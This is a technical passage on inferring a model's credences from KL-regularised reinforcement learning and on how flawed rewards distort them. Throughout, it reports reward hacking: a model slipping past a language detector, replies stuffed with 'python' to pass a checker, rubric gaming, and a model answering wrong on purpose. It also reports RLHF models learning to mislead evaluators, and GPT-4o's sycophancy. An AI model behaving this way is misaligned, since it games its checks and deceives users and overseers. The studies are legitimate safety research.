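- **Make the rewards random.** All answers then have the same chance of earning a reward, so the best policy is the reference itself. Any log-ratios that remain come from the algorithm.

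All of these require access to the training code. For questions with known answers, there is also a check that needs only the two models, β and some graded samples. The derivation showed that the objective J equals β·ln Z − β × KL(π‖π\*), where π\* is the predicted distribution. Rearranging gives the distance from it:

KL(π‖π\*) = ln Z − J/β

For a question with a fixed answer, Z is 1 − s0 + s0·exp(1/β), where s0 is the reference policy's success rate. J is the trained policy's success rate minus β times the average log-ratio over responses it samples.

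Suppose β is 0.1, the success rate rose from 20% to 90%, and the average log-ratio is 4. Then ln Z is 8.39, J is 0.5, and the distance from the optimum is 3.39. The optimal policy would have a success rate above 99.9% and an average log-ratio of about 1.6. The trained policy is therefore right less often than the optimal policy, even though it has moved further from the reference.

The distance combines all the reasons the model may miss the ideal distribution, including an inability to tell questions apart, even though the inverse can still work in that case. A distance near zero is therefore good evidence that training worked as the formula assumes, but a large one could have several causes. Comparing equally correct wordings and repeating the run can help narrow them down.

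## Checking whether the reward paid for correctness or approval

Even if training reaches the predicted distribution exactly, the recovered credence can be wrong, because the derivation works for any reward. If an answer y earns an expected reward of r(y), r(y) replaces p(y) in the formula, and the inverse returns r(y), apart from any shift needed to make the results sum to 1. r(y) is the chance that y is correct only if every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong one earns 0. An approval reward depends on whether a person or model judging the output likes it, so the inverse returns the chance that the judge likes y.

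### Errors that affect all answers equally

Suppose a checker passes correct answers at a rate t and wrong ones at a rate f, whatever the answer is. The expected reward, in a form equivalent to one given by Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, is then

r(y) = f + (t − f) × p(y)

When t is 0.9 and f is 0.2, two answers with credences of 0.7 and 0.3 have expected rewards of 0.69 and 0.41, which sum to 1.10. The inverse subtracts 0.05 from each to make them sum to 1, so it returns 0.64 and 0.36.

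The errors have multiplied each credence's distance from 1/K by t − f, which is 0.7 here. Dividing the distance of 0.14 by 0.7 gives 0.2, and adding 1/K = 0.5 gives the original credence of 0.7. This correction needs only the difference between t and f if exactly one listed answer is correct. If Z comes instead from replies without an answer, which earn nothing, the inverse returns 0.69. The correction is then (0.69 − 0.2)/0.7 = 0.7, which requires both t and f.

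Estimating β by regression on labelled questions makes this correction automatically, because the slope becomes β/(t − f). Without the correction, the errors can matter a great deal. The table uses error rates that Gupta and Joshi collected for three checkers of mathematics answers, and applies them to questions with two possible answers.

| Checker | Correct answers passed | Wrong answers passed | t − f | Result of inverting a credence of 0.9 |
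|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 89.6% | 0% | 0.896 | 0.858 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | 60.8% | 2.0% | 0.588 | 0.735 |
| General language model | 83.8% | 33.6% | 0.502 | 0.701 |

If t equals f, the reward carries no information and the inverse should return 1/K for every answer. If t is below f, the inverse ranks the answers backwards. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, found the same boundary when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs and added artificial errors to the rewards. Accuracy rose when t − f was positive and fell when it was negative. In their theory, which leaves out the KL penalty, the size of t − f changes only how fast training approaches its end point, but with a penalty it changes the end point too.

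GRPO's division by the standard deviation complicates the correction. Rad and colleagues show that, if the errors are random for each response, the gap in average advantage between correct and wrong responses is (t − f) divided by the standard deviation of the noisy reward. With t at 0.9 and f at 0.2, the errors shrink this gap by 30% when the policy succeeds half the time and by 77% when it succeeds 99% of the time, so no single factor corrects every credence.

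Random rewards are an extreme case in which t equals f, so the best policy is the reference itself. Yet Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards. Researchers still disagree about why, but inverting that model would have produced credences from a reward that contained no information about correctness.

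### Errors that depend on the answer

Real checkers accept some correct answers more often than others. Gupta and Joshi report that four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of a set of answers that were mathematically identical to the key but written differently. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.5 in each of two answers, A and B. The checker never passes a wrong answer, but it passes A 95% of the time when A is correct and B only 54% of the time when B is correct, because it handles B's notation badly. The inverse then returns a credence of 0.60 for A instead of 0.5.

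Training can shrink this error if the policy learns to write answers in a form the checker accepts. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on long sums with a checker that rejected every correct answer written in English. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and an OLMo model learned to get past the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. Both models still got better at the sums, though more slowly than with an accurate checker.

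Accepting wrong answers did more damage. When the checker passed any reply containing the word "python", the OLMo model learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker. Any answer in such a reply earns a reward of 1, so the inverse would return equal credences whatever the model's actual credences about the sum were.

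Error rates measured before training poorly predicted the results of training. Egashira and colleagues compared a checker that accepted answers slightly too high or too low with checkers that accepted errors in only one direction. The one-sided checkers made fewer mistakes at the start but led to worse results. With the two-sided checker, the share of wrong answers that passed rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. A correction for t and f should therefore use values measured on the trained policy's replies as well as the reference policy's.

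### When the wrong answer is more convincing

The errors are hardest to correct when f depends on how convincing an answer is. Suppose a model has credences of 0.7 in A and 0.3 in B, and judges approve either answer 90% of the time when it is correct. When A is wrong, they approve it 20% of the time. B sounds more plausible, so they approve it 80% of the time when it is wrong. The expected approval is

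- for A, 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69
- for B, 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.83

With β at 0.1 and a reference policy that gives each answer half the time, the trained policy answers A 20% of the time, compared with 98% under a correctness-only reward. The inverse then returns 0.43 for A and 0.57 for B, which reverses their order. In this example, the order reverses once judges approve more than 60% of wrong B answers.

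Drawing more replies from the trained policy doesn't help. Suppose instead that the model's credence in A were 0.25, and that judges approved 90% of correct answers and 62% of wrong ones, regardless of which answer was given. The expected approval would again be 0.69 for A and 0.83 for the other answer, and the trained policy would again answer A 20% of the time. More replies would give a more precise estimate of that 20%, but they wouldn't show whether the credence was 0.7 or 0.25.

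*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a general version of this limit. The complete record of a training run includes the questions, the sampled responses, the check's verdicts and the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients. If the check accepts every correct response but may also accept wrong ones, this record would be the same whichever of the accepted responses were actually correct. So no method that uses only the record can distinguish a run in which the check accepted wrong responses from one in which it didn't.

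Knowing that some accepted responses are wrong doesn't identify which ones. Moya and colleagues prove that for any method of labelling accepted responses as right or wrong, and any accepted response, some possible pattern of correctness makes the method mislabel that response at least half the time. They also prove that no adjustment to training based on the record alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct responses. The log-ratios come from the record, so these limits apply to the inversion.

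These are worst-case results, because every pattern of correctness that fits the check's verdicts is treated as possible. A real model's parameters also reflect its pretraining, in which it learned a good deal about what is true. A method that uses this knowledge might work, but confirming this would require correctness labels.

### How accepted errors spread

Under the ideal formula, correct responses and accepted errors earn the same reward, so their ratio stays the same. Moya and colleagues show how this ratio can change in a model with shared parameters. Accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so common errors tend to become more common. A change that favours correct responses over rejected ones can favour accepted errors even more.

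In a simulation, correctness fell throughout training when errors made up half of the accepted responses at the start. Correctness rose and then fell when errors made up 30%, and it kept rising when they made up 10%. The verifier's reward rose in all three cases.

Moya and colleagues then trained a language model with half a billion parameters to replace strings of digits according to given rules. The check covered only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that had the right last two digits but was wrong earlier in the string, so copying it earned the full reward. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on equal shares of correct answers and wrong answers that the check accepted, plus some rejected responses. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the check accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test questions, but only 2.2% were correct. Reinforcement learning had made the hint more probable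 and the correct answer less probable, so the inverse would rate the hint as more likely to be correct than the correct answer.

Moya and colleagues prevented this by labelling some of the accepted responses for correctness. They used the labels to make the errors they found less likely, and removed the part of each adjustment that would have changed how fast acceptance was growing. Correctness reached 97.2% when they labelled every accepted response and 95.2% when they labelled a quarter of them.

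For a model that has already finished training, labels can go into the inverse instead. With two answers and separate error rates f(A) and f(B),

p(A) = (d + t − f(A)) / (2t − f(A) − f(B))

where d is β times the log-ratio of A minus that of B. In the example with the convincing wrong answer, d is −0.14, so p(A) is 0.56/0.8, or 0.7. The result is fairly sensitive to the error rates. Estimating f(B) as 0.7 instead of 0.8 would give a credence of 0.62.

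Another option is a separate model of the judge that predicts approval from an answer's wording and correctness. One could build it by showing the judge convincing and unconvincing answers to questions with known solutions. This doesn't require labels for the questions of interest, but it assumes that the judge is equally easy to persuade on both sets of questions.

### Evidence that approval and correctness diverge

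Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used human evaluators to measure the gap between correctness and approval. One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Its reward came from a second model trained on human judgments of either this task or chatbot replies in general. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which option was right. Another model wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, and evaluators had ten minutes to judge each program.

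| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The trained question-answering models argued more consistently for wrong answers and made up more convincing evidence. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The problem therefore seems to have come from the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

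A correction based on error rates from before training would have been badly wrong here. If t had stayed at 0.9, the rise in f from 41% to 65% would have halved t − f, and the correction would have given about 0.6 for a true credence of 0.7.

The exponential formula predicts some of this change, because with a small β the trained policy favours the highest-reward traces for each answer. Under an approval reward, those traces contain the most convincing arguments, so the recovered number depends more on the most convincing argument for an answer than on a typical one.

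Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Their method worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than guessing on the model trained with the simple tests. In this case at least, internal activity could not easily replace correctness labels.

### Judges that favour confidence and completeness

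Reward models can favour confident wording regardless of the answer's content. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) added random confidence scores to pairs of responses, with one response in each pair known to be better. When the two responses were identical except for the score, the reward model ArmoRM gave a higher reward to the more confident version 2,884 times and to the less confident one 89 times. Without scores, it gave a higher reward to the worse response in 8% of pairs. This rose to 59% when the worse response had a high confidence score and the better one had a low score. A second reward model had a much weaker form of the same bias.

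Reward models of this type also use a different scale. Leng and colleagues describe the usual training method, in which the difference between two scores is the log-odds that people prefer one response to the other. A difference of 2 means that people prefer the higher-scoring response 88% of the time. If a policy trained on these scores reached its optimum, the two-answer inverse would turn that difference into a credence of 1.5. Mapping the result to between 0 and 1 would give a preference rate, which could still be far from the chance of being correct.

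Developers increasingly use language models as judges where no program can check the answer. The judge often follows a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the judge's score as the sum of the true reward, a bias and random noise. In the inverse, the noise averages out and any bias that is the same for all answers to a question cancels, but a bias towards longer or more flattering answers goes directly into the recovered credences.

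Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong judge. They compared each judge's decisions with those of a panel of three leading models. Before training, the weak judge wrongly credited a criterion in about 10% of its decisions on medical responses. Early in training, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the medical criteria that this judge had newly credited, and by the end it rejected 65%. With the strong judge, the rejection rate stayed between 15% and 21%.

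Using a stronger judge didn't fix the problems with the rubric. After training with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model's medical responses on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 while factual correctness fell by 0.85. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors and other faults. If the inverse returned 0.6 for a response to such a question, that would mean the response was expected to earn 60% of the rubric's points, some of them for disclaimers.

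### Rewards with several parts

Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, note that rewards often have separate components for correctness, use of sources and appropriate refusal, and that developers may introduce them in stages. The inverse returns the weighted sum of the components that were in use. If correctness has a weight of 0.8, its effect on the recovered credences is multiplied by 0.8, just as it would be if t − f were 0.8.

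A bonus for format often does no harm. For example, a bonus of 0.1 for putting the final answer in a box cancels if the model earns it equally often for every answer. A penalty for length is more likely to matter, because some answers take longer to reach. Suppose the credences are 0.7 in A and 0.3 in B, replies ending in A always exceed the length limit, replies ending in B never do, and the penalty is 0.2. The inverse then returns 0.6 for A. Anyone who knows the rule can correct this by adding 0.2 back to A's reward. If only some replies with the same answer are too long, it is better to invert each trace separately and add the penalty back before averaging.

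Approval is harder to subtract because its value for each answer is unknown. A mixed reward went wrong in OpenAI's April 25, 2025 update to GPT-4o. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

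OpenAI didn't publish the reward weights, but an invented example shows how much they matter. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 in A, but the user believes B and would give a thumbs-up to B 90% of the time and to A 30% of the time. If approval makes up 20% of the reward and correctness the rest, the inverse returns 0.60 for A. If approval makes up half, it returns 0.45. Once approval's share passes 40%, the inverse ranks B above A, even though the model's knowledge hasn't changed.

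The usual tests may not reveal such a shift. According to OpenAI, its automated evaluations generally looked good before the release and the users who tried the update seemed to like it, though some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

### Why guessing pays

Under a correctness-only reward, "I don't know" gets a reward of 0, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected reward. Suppose a reference policy says "I don't know" 60% of the time and otherwise picks one of ten guesses, each with a 0.1 chance of being correct. With β = 0.04, the formula multiplies each guess's probability relative to "I don't know" by exp(2.5), or about 12. The trained policy then says "I don't know" only 11% of the time, even though nine in ten of its guesses are wrong.

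Tu and colleagues counted how many factual questions models left unattempted before and after reasoning training. The counts can't be compared between rows because the question sets differed.

| Model | Unattempted by the original model | After supervised reasoning training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1,136 | 102 | 103 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,492 | 76 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 480 | Not reported | 81 |

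On questions that every version of a model attempted, accuracy fell from 12.5% to 10.0% for the smaller Qwen model and hardly changed for the larger one. It rose from 27.5% to 34.6% between DeepSeek-V3 and R1. So the extra attempts did not always reflect greater knowledge.

The Qwen figures are weak evidence about reinforcement learning, because supervised training had already removed nearly all the abstentions. That training used responses written by R1, so the Qwen models may have learned to imitate behavior that R1's own rewards had produced. The comparison between DeepSeek-V3 and R1 doesn't isolate the reward either, since R1's training also included supervised stages.

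Abstentions can help the inversion if the trained model still abstains sometimes. Like other replies without an answer, "I don't know" has a known reward of 0, which fixes Z. In the example, its log-ratio is −1.7 and that of each guess is 0.8. Multiplying the difference of 2.5 by β gives the correct chance of 0.1. If a developer gives abstaining a reward of 0.3, one has to add 0.3 to this result. Under a weak penalty, though, abstentions may become too rare to measure.

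### Approval on plain yes-or-no questions

One commenter on GPT-4's calibration argued that only the facts matter on plain yes-or-no questions. This argument is strongest for one-word replies, which leave no room for persuasive argument, extra length or confident phrasing. If the judge also knows the answer, rewarding approval is the same as rewarding correctness, and the inverse returns a credence as it would under a correctness-only reward.

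A judge who doesn't know the answer can only approve replies that match their own belief. The t − f correction still works if the judge's mistakes are equally common whichever answer is right, but it fails when judges share a misconception. Suppose the right answer is "no" for 80% of the questions in a class, but judges believe "yes" for 60% of them. The inverse then returns 0.6 for "yes", which matches the judges' beliefs, instead of the correct 0.2. A user who reveals an opinion in the question creates a similar problem, because OpenAI found that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable responses.

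The question-answering experiment by Wen and colleagues is close to this case because the model had only two options. But the model also had to argue for its choice, and evaluators noticed that the arguments had become more convincing, so the experiment doesn't refute the claim about one-word replies. Asking the same evaluators to judge the choices without the arguments would test that claim directly. If they rarely approved wrong choices, approval could substitute for correctness on questions like these.

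## Testing the recovered credences, and training for them directly

Most errors in the inversion still give a credence between 0 and 1, so a wrong result can look plausible. Such errors can be found by running the inversion where the right result is already known. The two-stage test proposed here first uses artificial questions with known answer frequencies, then real questions that the model didn't see in training.

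### Artificial questions with known frequencies

The first stage can use the design of *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, in which Michael Bereket and Jure Leskovec simulated 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories. They picked a random frequency of "yes" for each category and drew the answers at that frequency, so the category was the only clue. For the inversion, each question could name an invented type of stone and ask whether a specimen is A or B. The model would reply with a single letter and no reasoning, so its output scores would give the answer probabilities directly. A program can write as many of these questions as training needs, so none has to appear twice and memorising them wouldn't help.

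The reference policy's answer rates should be unrelated to the frequencies. Fine-tuning could make it answer A 80% of the time in half the categories and 20% of the time in the rest. Training should then use a policy-first penalty with undivided rewards, because that rule has the simplest inverse. With β at 0.2, no trained probability should fall below about 0.17%, or one reply in 600, so both answers keep appearing in the samples.

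The table shows what four categories would look like if training reached its optimum. The temperature is the one that minimizes cross-entropy loss over the four categories. The calibration curve is the best-fitting curve that never assigns a lower credence to a higher trained probability.

| Reference probability of A | True share of A | Trained probability | After a temperature of 2.06 | After a calibration curve | Exponential inverse |
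|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.351 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.967 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.649 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.932 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The reference policy's bias makes the trained probability higher in the second row than in the fourth, although A is correct less often in the second. The curve can't reverse this order, so at best it gives both categories 0.80. The inverse can, because it also uses the reference probabilities.

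The recovered credences should match the actual shares of A in the questions used in training, which can differ from the intended shares. In a category with 500 questions and an intended share of 0.7, the actual share has a standard error of 0.02. Plotting the recovered credences against the actual shares would help diagnose a failure. Points on a straight line through (½, ½) with a slope other than 1 suggest that the effective β differs from the stated one. Points scattered around the line suggest errors in measurement or training.

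This stage has a good chance of working, because Gao and colleagues predicted the trained probabilities of one-letter answers to within about 0.01 in a similar setting. A harder run could then replace the training rule with ordinary GRPO and use the matching inverse, and another could let the model reason before it answers. Making these changes one at a time would show which one breaks the inversion.

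### Real questions and four baselines

The second stage needs multiple-choice questions with exactly one correct answer. A reasonable split would be 10,000 questions for training, 1,000 for fitting the baselines and 2,000 for the test. The inverse would have to beat four simpler estimates on the test questions:

- the trained policy's raw probabilities
- the reference policy's probabilities, which may already be well calibrated if the model answers immediately
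- the trained probabilities after temperature scaling
- the trained probabilities after a fitted calibration curve

If the reference probabilities did as well as the inverse, the inversion would have recovered only what was already available before training. The temperature and the curve have an advantage because they use 1,000 labelled answers, while the inverse uses none if β is known. A regression that predicts correctness from both policies' probabilities, fitted to the same labels, would be an even stronger baseline. If it clearly outperformed the inverse, a developer with labels would have little reason to use the formula.

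Even random guessing can get a perfect ECE, so the test should also report the Brier score and the AUROC. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if not). The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

With two possible answers, applying a temperature or a rising curve can change the AUROC only by creating ties. The inverse can change it without creating ties, so AUROC is the measure that the inversion could improve most.

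Raw answer frequencies may be hard to beat for ranking answers by confidence. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with correctness rewards on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. They ranked the model's answers by confidence and calculated the error rate among the most confident answers, averaged over every possible cut-off. This average was 0.56 when they used the model's stated confidence, and 0.37 when they used the share of eight replies that agreed with its main answer. Agreement therefore gave the better ranking, although the training did not reward useful rankings.

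A small check by Yang and colleagues is the closest thing to an inversion in the work discussed here. They calculated whole-reply log-ratios for 32 replies to one competition problem, which is where they found the bias towards longer replies. They didn't convert the log-ratios into credences or group the replies by answer, so we can't infer much from their check about how the proposed test would turn out.

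### What rescaling achieves

Rescaling can fix a model's average confidence without making its confidence more informative. Luo and colleagues tested their correctness-only model on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and fitted a temperature to its stated confidence. The best temperature was about 47.9. Dividing the logit of a stated confidence by this temperature turns 0.9 into 0.51, and even answers stated as certain ended up at 0.62.

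The temperature of 47.9 depends partly on where the code caps stated confidences. A stated confidence of 1 has an infinite logit, so no temperature can lower it unless the code first caps it just below 1. The figure of 0.62 implies a cap about one ten-billionth below 1. With a cap of 0.999, a temperature of 14 would have had the same effect on those answers. The 47.9 does show severe overconfidence, but it isn't comparable between models.

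Scaling also didn't help identify the answers worth trusting. Luo and colleagues looked for a confidence cut-off above which at least 75% of answers were right. On the validation questions, the answers with the highest stated confidence were right 66.6% of the time, and scaling didn't change this because it kept the answers in the same order. The experiment rescaled stated confidence, not answer probabilities, so it doesn't show how well temperature scaling would do in the proposed test.

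A model that writes "0.9" as its confidence might have written "0.7" on another attempt. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao et al., 2026) replaced the written number with an average over the digits the model could have written. For a Qwen3-8B model trained with GRPO on mathematics, this improved the ranking of correct answers above incorrect ones, raising the AUROC from 0.775 to 0.864 without any further training. The ECE hardly changed, from 0.199 to 0.192. The model's output scores therefore contained more information about correctness than its written numbers did, but they were still poorly calibrated.

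### A reward for stating the true chance

Developers who control the training can instead reward the model for stating its chance of being right. In RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards), the method that *Beyond Binary Rewards* proposes, the model gives an answer followed by a confidence c and earns

z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the answer has a chance p of being correct. The squared term is (1 − c)² with probability p and c² with probability 1 − p, so its average is

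p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The average of z is p. Subtracting the average of the squared term leaves

expected reward = p² − (c − p)²

The second term is zero only when c equals p, so the model does best by reporting the true chance. If p is 0.7, reporting 0.7 earns 0.49 on average, reporting 0.9 earns 0.45 and reporting 1 earns 0.40. The first term, p², grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. An alternative answer with a 0.3 chance of being correct could earn at most 0.09 on average.

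Without the z term in the formula, the best expected reward is −p(1 − p), which is −0.21 for an answer with a 0.7 chance of being correct but 0 for an answer that is certainly wrong. A model could then maximize its expected reward by giving such a wrong answer and reporting a confidence of 0. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports this behavior in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on HotpotQA questions with some of the source passages removed.

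| Reward | Best expected reward | Accuracy, easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | p | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| −(c − z)² | −p(1 − p) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| z − 2(c − z)² | 2p² − p | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| z − (c − z)² (RLCR) | p² | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |

Doubling the weight on the squared term makes the best expected reward negative whenever p is below ½, so a deliberately wrong answer has a higher expected reward. As expected, the relative loss of accuracy was largest on the hard questions, where the model lost more than half of its correct answers, compared with about a sixth on the easy ones.

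Tan and colleagues also work out which other rewards have the right incentives. Let f(c) be the reward for a correct answer and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. Reporting the true chance is optimal if some function w(c), never negative, makes the slope of f equal to w(c)·(1 − c) and the slope of g equal to −w(c)·c. The slope of the expected reward is then

p·w(c)·(1 − c) − (1 − p)·w(c)·c = w(c)·(p − c)

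This derivative is positive when the reported confidence is too low and negative when it is too high. To avoid rewarding deliberate errors, a correct answer must also receive at least as much reward as a wrong one when the reported confidence is close to 0. RLCR has w(c) = 2 for every c. A correctness-only reward has w(c) = 0, so the reward is the same whatever confidence the model reports, and training on it does not correct inaccurate reports.

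The stated confidence, like an ideal recovered credence, is a rate of past reward, so memorising a question still pushes it to 0 or 1. But reading it doesn't require knowing β or the reference policy.

A weak penalty helps when the model is trained to report its credences directly, because the reports then fall closer to p. For a fixed answer, with a policy-first penalty on the reported number, the best policy reports c with probability proportional to π0(c)·exp(−(c − p)²/β). If the reference policy is about equally likely to report any number near p, the reports have a standard deviation of √(β/2) around p, which is 0.14 when β is 0.04 and 0.02 when β is 0.001. Inversion would be close to hopeless with a β of 0.001.

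### How well RLCR works

Later studies that used RLCR as a baseline found that it greatly improved calibration. The table compares RLCR with correctness-only training in experiments by Luo and colleagues on Qwen2.5-7B and by Fan and colleagues on Qwen3-8B.

| Study | Training questions | Test questions | ECE, correctness-only | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | HotPotQA | Similar | 0.56 | 0.05 |
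| Luo and colleagues | HotPotQA | Other types | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| Luo and colleagues | Mathematics | Similar | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Luo and colleagues | Mathematics | Other types | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Fan and colleagues | Mathematics | Similar | 0.199 | 0.159 |
| Fan and colleagues | Code | Similar | 0.182 | 0.075 |

The studies disagree about whether training for credences directly lowers accuracy. In theory it shouldn't, because the expected reward rises with p. Fan and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 70.6% to 68.2% in mathematics and from 58.1% to 55.3% in code. Each drop is a little under twice its combined standard error. Tan and colleagues found that the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell on nine of their ten groups of test questions, by at most 2.1 points. On MedQA, Luo and colleagues found that all their trained models scored between 57% and 59%. A loss of a point or two seems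 likely in some settings, but these results don't establish a general trade-off.

However, a reward can satisfy all of Tan and colleagues' conditions and still train a model badly. One such reward, which gives c for a correct answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, reduced accuracy on the easier problems of a hard mathematics set from 53.1% to 33.1%. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* proposes rewarding the answer and the stated confidence separately, so that the two don't interfere.

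A model can also have a low ECE but rank its answers poorly by confidence. Luo and colleagues selected HotPotQA questions that three trained models all got right or all got wrong, and compared each model's average stated confidence. They trained the third model with their own method, RLSR, which rewards correct answers more, and penalizes wrong ones more, the higher their confidence ranks within a batch.

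| Training | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | ECE on similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| RLCR | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| RLSR | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.24 |

RLCR brought the average confidence close to the overall accuracy but separated right answers from wrong ones by only 0.06. RLSR separated them much better, although its confidence scores weren't accurate probabilities. On MedQA, Luo and colleagues chose cut-offs for 75% accuracy, which gave 72.2% for RLCR and 78.9% for RLSR on new questions. But the cut-offs kept only 1.4% and 3.0% of the 1,273 test questions, or about 18 and 38 answers, so the comparison is weak evidence.

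Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trace the poor separation to the numbers models tend to write before training. Three models reported a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their replies, including many wrong ones. Reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers the model writes, so it rarely reinforces low ones. When they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell but AUROC didn't rise. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, while the average stated confidence was only 9.7% lower.

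Wang, Luo and colleagues proposed a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. For each of the model's own replies, they set a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the reply's correctness. They chose the training examples so that every target value appeared equally often. They report that this improved calibration and ranking for five confidence-training methods over 16 benchmarks, while accuracy stayed about the same.

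### Reading confidence from a reserved token

The model doesn't have to write its confidence as a number. LaSeR, the method that Yang and colleagues developed, uses a token that the model's vocabulary includes but that ordinary text never contains. When the model has finished a reply, the program looks up the probability that this reserved token would come next and calculates the score

s = βv × ln(π(token)/π0(token))

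This has the same form as the exponential inverse, but without the awkward term for Z. The token's reference probability is about e^−23, or one in ten billion, after almost any reply. Even if training multiplied it by exp(1/βv), which is e^10 when βv is 0.1, the token would still be so rare that Z would be almost exactly 1. Because the reference log probability is nearly constant, Yang and colleagues replace it with −23 and don't need to run the reference model. Here βv is a scale that the developer picks, separate from the strength of the KL penalty, which was zero in their training.

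LaSeR fits the log-ratio directly by adding the squared error (s − z)² to the training loss, rather than relying on reinforcement learning to produce the right value. For replies with a chance p of being correct, the average error is (s − p)² + p(1 − p), by the same algebra as for RLCR, so it is smallest when s equals p. For a reply with a 0.7 chance of being correct, training should therefore raise the token's log probability from −23 to −16. The token is still far too unlikely to appear in the text, so the fit barely changes the model's answers.

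Yang and colleagues weight the errors so that correct and wrong replies count equally in each batch, which moves the score away from the true chance of being correct. If 80% of the replies in a batch are correct, each wrong reply counts four times as much as each correct one. The best score for a reply with a 0.9 chance of being correct is then 0.9/(0.9 + 4 × 0.1), or 0.69. Multiplying the odds of the score by four would recover the 0.9, but only if the share of correct replies stayed the same during training. Training without the weights is therefore a better way to obtain credences.

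The weights suit Yang and colleagues' purpose, which was to sort right replies from wrong ones. They measured this with an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the accuracy on right replies and the accuracy on wrong ones. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 49.2 after ordinary GRPO when prompted to check its own replies, and 79.6 with LaSeR. A separate 72-billion-parameter reward model scored 80.0 on the LaSeR model's replies. Average accuracy at solving the problems rose slightly, from 41.8% to 42.7%. On general reasoning questions, the F1 score during training was only 65 to 70. The F1 scores measure sorting at a cut-off of 0.5, not calibration.

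Fan and colleagues designed a similar method, CREDO, specifically for calibration. It reserves one token for high confidence and one for low, and measures confidence as the high-confidence token's share of their combined probability. In one mathematics run, the CREDO model had an ECE of 0.094 and an accuracy of 75.3%, both better than those of their RLCR and GRPO models.

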